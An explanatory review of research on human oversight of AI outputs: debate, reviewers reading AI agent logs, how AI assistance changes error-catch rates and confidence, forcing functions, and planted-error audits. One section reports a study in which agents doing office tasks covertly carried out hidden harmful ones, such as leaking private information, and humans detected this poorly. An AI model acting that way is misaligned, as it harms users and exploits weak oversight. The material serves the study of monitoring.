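In Rahman and colleagues' 2025 paper, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged disputed factual claims, such as claims about COVID-19, after reading either a debate between two AIs or the arguments of only one. Those who read the debate were more accurate, and their confidence was better calibrated. The study supports debate over a single adviser, but it does not show that AI help made people more overconfident than no help at all.

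This seems to conflict with Recchia and colleagues' first study, in which arguments for both answers made Brier scores worse. How often the single adviser is right may explain much of the difference. Recchia and colleagues point out that in many debate experiments, the single adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose one person always gives the adviser's answer a probability of 80%, and another, who is more doubtful after reading both sides, always gives it 60%.

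| Brier score (lower is better) | Always says 80% | Always says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right 75% of the time | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Adviser right 50% of the time | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The same doubt makes the score slightly worse with the better adviser and much better with the worse one. Debate will therefore appear to improve calibration in an experiment where advisers are wrong half the time, whether or not it helps people tell good arguments from bad ones. At work, where most outputs are right, debate would have to help reviewers catch more errors to be worth using.

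### Reading the logs of AI agents

Some reviewers have to read everything an AI agent did and decide whether it misbehaved, which is a larger task than fact-checking a sentence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues included records of agents' actions among 1,886 test items, along with questions on science, facts and long texts. They compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

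In one set of records, agents did an ordinary office task, such as organising emails, and some also carried out a hidden harmful one, such as leaking private information. People who judged whether the behaviour was suspicious were right only 44% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5-mini. About two-thirds of the records in the full set were deceptive, so a person who called every one suspicious would have been right more often than either.

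On the deception tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC about 0.5), so reviewers could not use that confidence to decide which verdicts to question.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the items where the model was least confident. Individual accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's own. It rose by 17 points when the model's preferred answer was right, but by only 5 points, which could be chance, when that answer was wrong. So people improved mostly by adopting the model's correct answers rather than by catching its mistakes.

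Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without the researchers' AI help, the expected calibration error for the group's majority answers was about 16 points before any adjustment. This error could reflect overconfidence or underconfidence, and Xu and colleagues do not compare the confidence of people with and without help. The people without help could also use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them completely. The study therefore does not show that AI help widened the gap between confidence and accuracy, or that confidence was high.

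### Surer raters who catch fewer errors

A larger study from October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, does have evidence about confidence. Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items related to AI safety, such as whether a household robot should carry out a plan or whether an AI's message was deceptive. The people worked either alone or with one of two kinds of help.

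In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a reason for each. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Gemini often left little to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so people mostly reviewed its work.

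The table shows the accuracy of majority answers from groups of three people. The last two columns include only the items that the model behind each kind of help got wrong on its own.

| | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy on the model's errors, without help | Accuracy on the model's errors, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

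People without help were right on 62.5% of all items, so neither kind of help changed overall accuracy much. But people with help were right far less often on the items that the models got wrong. In the example with 50 errors in 1,000 letters, if the catch rate fell from 37% to 21%, reviewers would miss about 8 more errors, but the share of approved letters that were good would drop by less than one percentage point.

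Without help, people correctly refused 89.7% of detailed robot plans that were unsafe. They refused 81.2% with Sonnet's possible answers and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions. With help, they also accepted more of the safe plans, so the help may have made them more willing to approve plans in general.

People who had Gemini's help were also more confident than people without it. This does not show that they were more overconfident, because accuracy across all items also rose by 2 points with Gemini's help, the confidence scale had only five steps, and Shi and colleagues do not report how far average confidence exceeded accuracy.

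The study also cannot show that the help caused these differences. Shi and colleagues collected the three sets of judgments in separate rounds and cannot establish that they assigned people at random. The help people saw sometimes differed from the answers used to identify the models' errors. On some factual questions, for example, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people.

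One case shows how help can change both answers and confidence. People had to choose between two nearly identical chatbot replies to a question about music and hormones. One reply ended by asking about a movie the user had seen. Three people working alone chose that reply, which was also the user's favourite, and each was 50% confident. In its prepared answers, Gemini called the mention of a movie irrelevant and recommended the other reply. All three people who saw Gemini's answers chose the other reply, with an average confidence of 75%. But they had not seen the earlier conversation, so Gemini's objection may have been reasonable, and the example shows a change of opinion more clearly than a failure of reasoning.

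Higher confidence can also change who makes the decision. Shi and colleagues tested a rule that uses the person's answer when the person is more confident than the AI, after adjusting both confidence scores to match past accuracy. The rule used people's answers more often when they had help from Gemini. The combined system was 0.5 points less accurate with this help than when people worked alone, though the difference could be due to chance. An insurance office that used such a rule would give more decisions to its assessors just when they had become less likely to correct the AI.

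## How confidence affects checking, and what improves it

Confidence matters to oversight mainly because it affects how much a reviewer checks. Psychologists have found that people look for more information when they feel unsure than when they feel sure, even if their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. An overconfident reviewer may therefore miss errors that another look would have caught.

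### Confidence and the decision to look again

People are usually less confident on harder questions, so they might check more because a question is hard rather than because they feel unsure. Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, separated these explanations with a perceptual task. They made some judgments hard by giving weak evidence and others by giving evidence that varied a lot. People were equally accurate in both conditions but less confident when the evidence varied a lot. When 20 participants could ask for more information before answering, they did so more often in the condition that made them less confident. A repeat of the experiment with 50 people had the same result.

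In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, participants judged colours and could choose to see the display again. They did so more often in conditions where they were less confident, even after adjustment for accuracy and response time.

People also use their confidence to decide what to check when it is a poor guide to accuracy. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review, describes a study in which French participants judged whether headlines about democracy, social justice and ecology were true. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, yet they were more likely to want further information, for a small fee, about the headlines they felt less sure of. A reviewer whose confidence was such a poor guide would check many correct outputs and leave many wrong ones unchecked.

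*Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) studied overconfidence in an experiment without AI, in which 86 students diagnosed imaginary patients from a few symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each student to study a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, to have it available throughout, or to go without it. After each of the first two diagnoses, students could ask for another symptom or stop.

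| | No sheet | Sheet for five minutes | Sheet throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap at the first diagnosis | 16 points | 28 points | 12 points |
| Asked for more after the first diagnosis | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Asked for more after the second diagnosis | 45% | 33% | 61% |

The students who had studied the sheet briefly were the most overconfident and asked for the least information. But studying the sheet changed what they knew as well as how sure they felt, so confidence may not be the only reason they asked for less. Asking for less did not visibly hurt their accuracy, which was about the same as that of the other two groups. In an earlier round where everyone saw all the symptoms, the extra symptoms had not clearly improved accuracy.

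### When another check is worth it

Checking takes time, so a reviewer should not check everything twice. A simple rule is to check again only if:

(1 − confidence) × cost of an error > cost of checking

The left side is the average loss the reviewer expects from leaving the output alone. The rule assumes that another check would find any error. Suppose a mistake in a decision letter costs the insurer $500, and rechecking the letter costs $30 in assessor time. Two assessors each have a pile of letters, 90% of which are correct.

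| | Calibrated assessor | Overconfident assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Letters that are correct | 90% | 90% |
| Stated confidence | 90% | 97% |
| Expected loss without another check | 0.10 × $500 = $50 | 0.03 × $500 = $15 |
| Checks again for $30? | Yes | No |
| Actual average cost per letter | $30 | $50 |

The overconfident assessor follows the rule correctly but costs the insurer an extra $20 per letter.

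With these costs, checking stops being worthwhile at 94% confidence (1 − 30/500). Overconfidence changes the decision only when the assessor's confidence is above 94% and the true chance of being right is below it. Someone who is 80% sure and right 65% of the time is overconfident by 15 points but will still check. The 7-point gap in the table does more harm, so the average gap doesn't show how many useful checks people will skip. The break-even point also depends on the kind of check. The office's earlier rule of escalating anything below 75% would make sense if escalation cost $125, a quarter of the cost of an error.

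Discrimination, meaning being more confident when right than when wrong, also saves money. Suppose two assessors are each right about 90 of 100 letters, and both have an overconfidence gap of zero. The first is 90% sure of every letter and should check them all. This costs $3,000 and avoids ten errors worth $5,000, for a net saving of $2,000. The second is 98% sure of 80 letters and 58% sure of the other 20, and both figures are accurate. This assessor checks only the 20 doubtful letters, which costs $600 and avoids an average of 8.4 errors worth $4,200, for a net saving of $3,600.

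Real checks miss some errors. If another check would find only 40% of errors, its expected benefit for the calibrated assessor falls from $50 to $20, less than the $30 it costs. Both assessors should then stop, so the second one's overconfidence does no harm. Making checks cheaper or more effective can therefore matter as much as correcting confidence. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites research that fits this. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations of an AI's answer reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

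### Confidence before and after seeing the output

High confidence has a different effect when a person has it before seeing the AI's answer. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 121 people to predict from short company summaries whether a share price would rise or fall. Participants made a prediction, saw an AI's prediction and then made a final one. The table shows how often they switched to the AI's prediction when it differed from their first.

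| Confidence in the first prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 27.9% | 20.9% |
| Below the median | 41.2% | 43.2% |

Confident people resisted the AI whether it was right or wrong. A small exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows the same tendency. When 27 participants disagreed with an AI about a puzzle, they adopted its answer 82% of the time at the lowest level of confidence and 36% at the highest.

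Takayanagi and colleagues propose "self-confidence shaping", which means raising or lowering people's confidence so that they use advice better. They report that it could improve the performance of a person and an AI together by nearly 50%. But this figure is the 48% relative increase in how often people would switch, from 27.9% to 41.2% in the table, not in how often they would be right. It covers only cases in which a confident person disagreed with an AI that was right, and accuracy in those cases would rise by 13 percentage points.

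The researchers also didn't change anyone's confidence; they compared predictions that people had already made with more or less confidence, and those predictions may have differed in other ways. To get the full benefit, a system would have to lower people's confidence when the AI was right and raise it when the AI was wrong, but a system that could identify the AI's wrong answers could correct them instead. If a system lowered confidence in every case, the table suggests that people would accept 13 points more of the right answers but also 22 points more of the wrong ones.

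Once reviewers have seen the output, high confidence gives them a reason to stop looking for errors. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers as they read and researched them. If confidence leads people to stop searching, a reviewer who reacted the same way would stop too soon. This is an inference, because the experiments that link confidence to information seeking did not involve AI output. If it is right, the timing of a warning matters. Making assessors doubt themselves before they see a letter could lead them to defer to the AI, while making them doubt their approval afterwards could lead them to check the letter again.

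### Deciding before seeing the output

Designers have tried to protect people's own judgment with cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these designs in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement. In one design, they decided first and could revise after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it.

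The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised accuracy in these cases from 8% to 27%. But people working without AI got 49% of the same cases right, so the designs removed only part of the harm from wrong suggestions. Across all meals, accuracy was nearly the same with the forcing designs (57%) as without them (56%).

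The three designs did not differ significantly, so the results don't show that deciding first works better than waiting. The researchers asked how much participants trusted the AI, but not how sure they were of their own answers. Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of psychiatric decisions about violence risk, in which three such designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 participants. The designs were least effective for people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

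*Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further by having the person and the AI decide independently, with a tiebreaker to settle any disagreement. This produced more accurate decisions than giving people the AI's advice. In another comparison, based on more than 50,000 choices, it also did better than advice with explanations, except where people were no more accurate than a coin toss. People who received advice were not good enough at telling right advice from wrong, and they relied on it too little overall.

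In the earlier example, an assessor is right on 66% of claims and the AI on 75%. If their mistakes are unrelated and the tiebreaker is another assessor who is right 66% of the time, the final decisions will be right on 77% of claims:

0.495 + 0.42 × 0.66 = 0.77

The first term is the share of claims on which the assessor and the AI are both right, and 0.42 is the share on which they disagree. Sending the disputed claims to a second assessor is only slightly more accurate than using the AI alone, and it requires a second assessor for 42% of the claims. But it gives the office sound reasons for confidence, because decisions on which the assessor and the AI agreed are right 85% of the time, and the disputed ones 66% of the time.

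It is harder to keep the assessor's judgment separate from the AI's when the AI writes a whole letter, because an assessor who writes their own first saves no time. The assessor could instead decide the outcome and the amount before opening the AI's letter. Comparing that decision with the letter might reveal a wrong payment, but not a false statement in the reasons.

### Prompts, pauses and explanations

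Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested prompts on a task much closer to review. They showed 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft. After first judging whether the output was ready to use, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, others had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed, others did both, and a control group had no prompt.

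According to the abstract, the prompt about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. The group given that prompt missed the fewest errors, but the difference was significant only compared with the "what if" group, which missed the most. None of the prompts differed significantly from having no prompt. The "what if" prompt may therefore have made people worse at catching errors, rather than the assumptions prompt making them better. Participants still considered the "what if" prompt more helpful.

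An adjusted analysis in the same paper makes the result harder to interpret. As printed, it gives the assumptions group lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group, although the assumptions group had the higher unadjusted average. It also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards. Participants rated their confidence in the AI's plan and draft, not in their own decisions, so the study doesn't show whether they were overconfident in those decisions.

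People may need different kinds of help as their trust in an AI changes. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked laypeople to answer school science questions and doctors to diagnose written cases. For each question, participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, answered again and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

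When people rated their trust above 8, the researchers then had the AI give reasons why its answer might be wrong. This reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20% on high-trust questions where the person and the AI had initially disagreed. Giving such reasons every time helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. Making people pause for ten seconds when their trust was high also reduced overreliance.

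These participants were taking advice and learned the right answer after every question. An assessor who never finds out which approvals were wrong may have no good basis for a trust rating. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour alone, but could not do so accurately. Participants rated their confidence only on a scale from "not confident" to "very confident", so we can't tell from the study whether the overconfidence gap shrank.

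### What works for learners

Other designs aim to help people learn with AI rather than catch its mistakes. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, participants practised fractions with a chatbot that gave complete answers only on request. Between questions, some participants received feedback on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds of their asking for a complete answer and improved their scores on a later test without AI. Offering more points for using less help had no clear effect on either outcome.

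This feedback changed reliance and accuracy, but the study is a poor test of whether it can reduce overconfidence, because participants underestimated their test scores in every condition. Apart from the errors that reviewers look for, the chatbot's complete answers were also a problem because even a correct answer can stop someone from practising.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with three alternatives. The first, modelled on a more knowledgeable "future self", encouraged people to explain ideas themselves. The second used quizzes to make them consider opposing answers, and the third gave hints. The 85 participants learned about an academic concept and solved a puzzle about weighing coins, then rated their understanding and took a short test.

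People with the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3 on the test. The "future self" group rated theirs at 4.32 and scored 2.36. With both scales converted to 0–100%, the gap between rated and tested understanding falls from about 28 points to 4. Higher scores account for 15 points of that change and lower self-ratings for 8. But a rating of 4.65 doesn't mean people thought they had a 91% chance of being right, and the difference in test scores could be due to chance. The clearest improvement was on the puzzle, where people given hints did much better than those with the ordinary chatbot.

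The table compares the remedies by what they changed.

| Remedy | Tested on | Reliance | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, waiting or clicking | Advice-takers | Followed fewer wrong answers | Better when the AI was wrong, similar overall | Not measured |
| Prompts about an AI's plan | Reviewers | No clear change | No clear change | Not measured |
| Reasons for doubt when trust is high | Advice-takers, including doctors | Followed fewer wrong answers | Better when trust was high | Not measured |
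| Feedback on requests for help | Learners | Fewer requests for complete answers | Better without AI | No overconfidence to reduce |
| "Future self" explanations | Learners | Not measured | No clear change | Seemed smaller, but only on a rough scale |
| Hints | Learners | Not measured | Better on the puzzle | Seemed larger than with "future self" explanations, on the same rough scale |

Most of these designs aim to change how people use AI, and none of the studies shows a clear reduction in the gap between stated probability and accuracy. Following fewer wrong answers is valuable, but it doesn't guarantee better calibration. A reviewer who rejects more of the AI's errors may also become more confident in their own judgment, so the gap may stay the same or grow. Other remedies, such as paying people for right answers, displaying the AI's confidence or giving arguments for both sides, may also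 fail to improve calibration, and researchers can't tell unless they measure confidence as well.

### Planted errors and feedback on catch rates

An office can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding errors on purpose. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did this with 12 people who had teaching experience. They scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated how much they agreed, and could revise their own score. They knew the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed some of its scores by at least two points.

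The participants disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They disagreed with 29% of the errors when the AI's score was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. They missed more than half of the planted errors even though they had all chosen their own scores before seeing the AI's. These first scores often differed from one another, so some may have been close to the planted score by chance.

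Participants rarely revised their scores, whether the AI was right or wrong. This did little harm in the experiment, because someone who noticed a bad AI score could keep their own. But in an office that sends the AI's output to customers unless someone objects, the 56% of errors that participants missed would have reached customers.

Real errors may be harder to catch than the planted ones in Dong and colleagues' study, which kept only errors that people could verify from the video itself. When one video placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division, all 12 participants missed the mistake, but the AI caught it. A reviewer who didn't know the correct stage could miss the same mistake in an AI's output, however carefully they read it.

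Dong and colleagues did not tell participants how many planted errors they had caught or ask them to guess. A field trial could do both by hiding known errors among real outputs, asking reviewers what share they thought they had caught, and then telling some of them the true share. The office would need to remove any remaining planted errors before releasing the outputs. Comparing the reviewers who received this feedback with those who did not would show whether it improved their estimates and led them to check more.

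The stopping rule shows why this could help. In the earlier example, an AI made errors in 20% of its letters, and an assessor caught 40% of those errors but believed they caught 80%. That assessor would be 95% sure of each approval, just above the 94% break-even point, and would stop checking. An assessor who knew their catch rate was 40% would be 87% sure and would ask for another check if it cost $30 and was likely to find any remaining error.

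An office would need many planted errors to measure one person's catch rate precisely. If an assessor catches 22 out of 50, or 44%, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 58%. With 100 planted errors, the same catch rate would still give an interval of about 34% to 54%. That is precise enough to correct an assessor who believes they catch 80%, but not to tell whether a month of training has raised their catch rate by five points.
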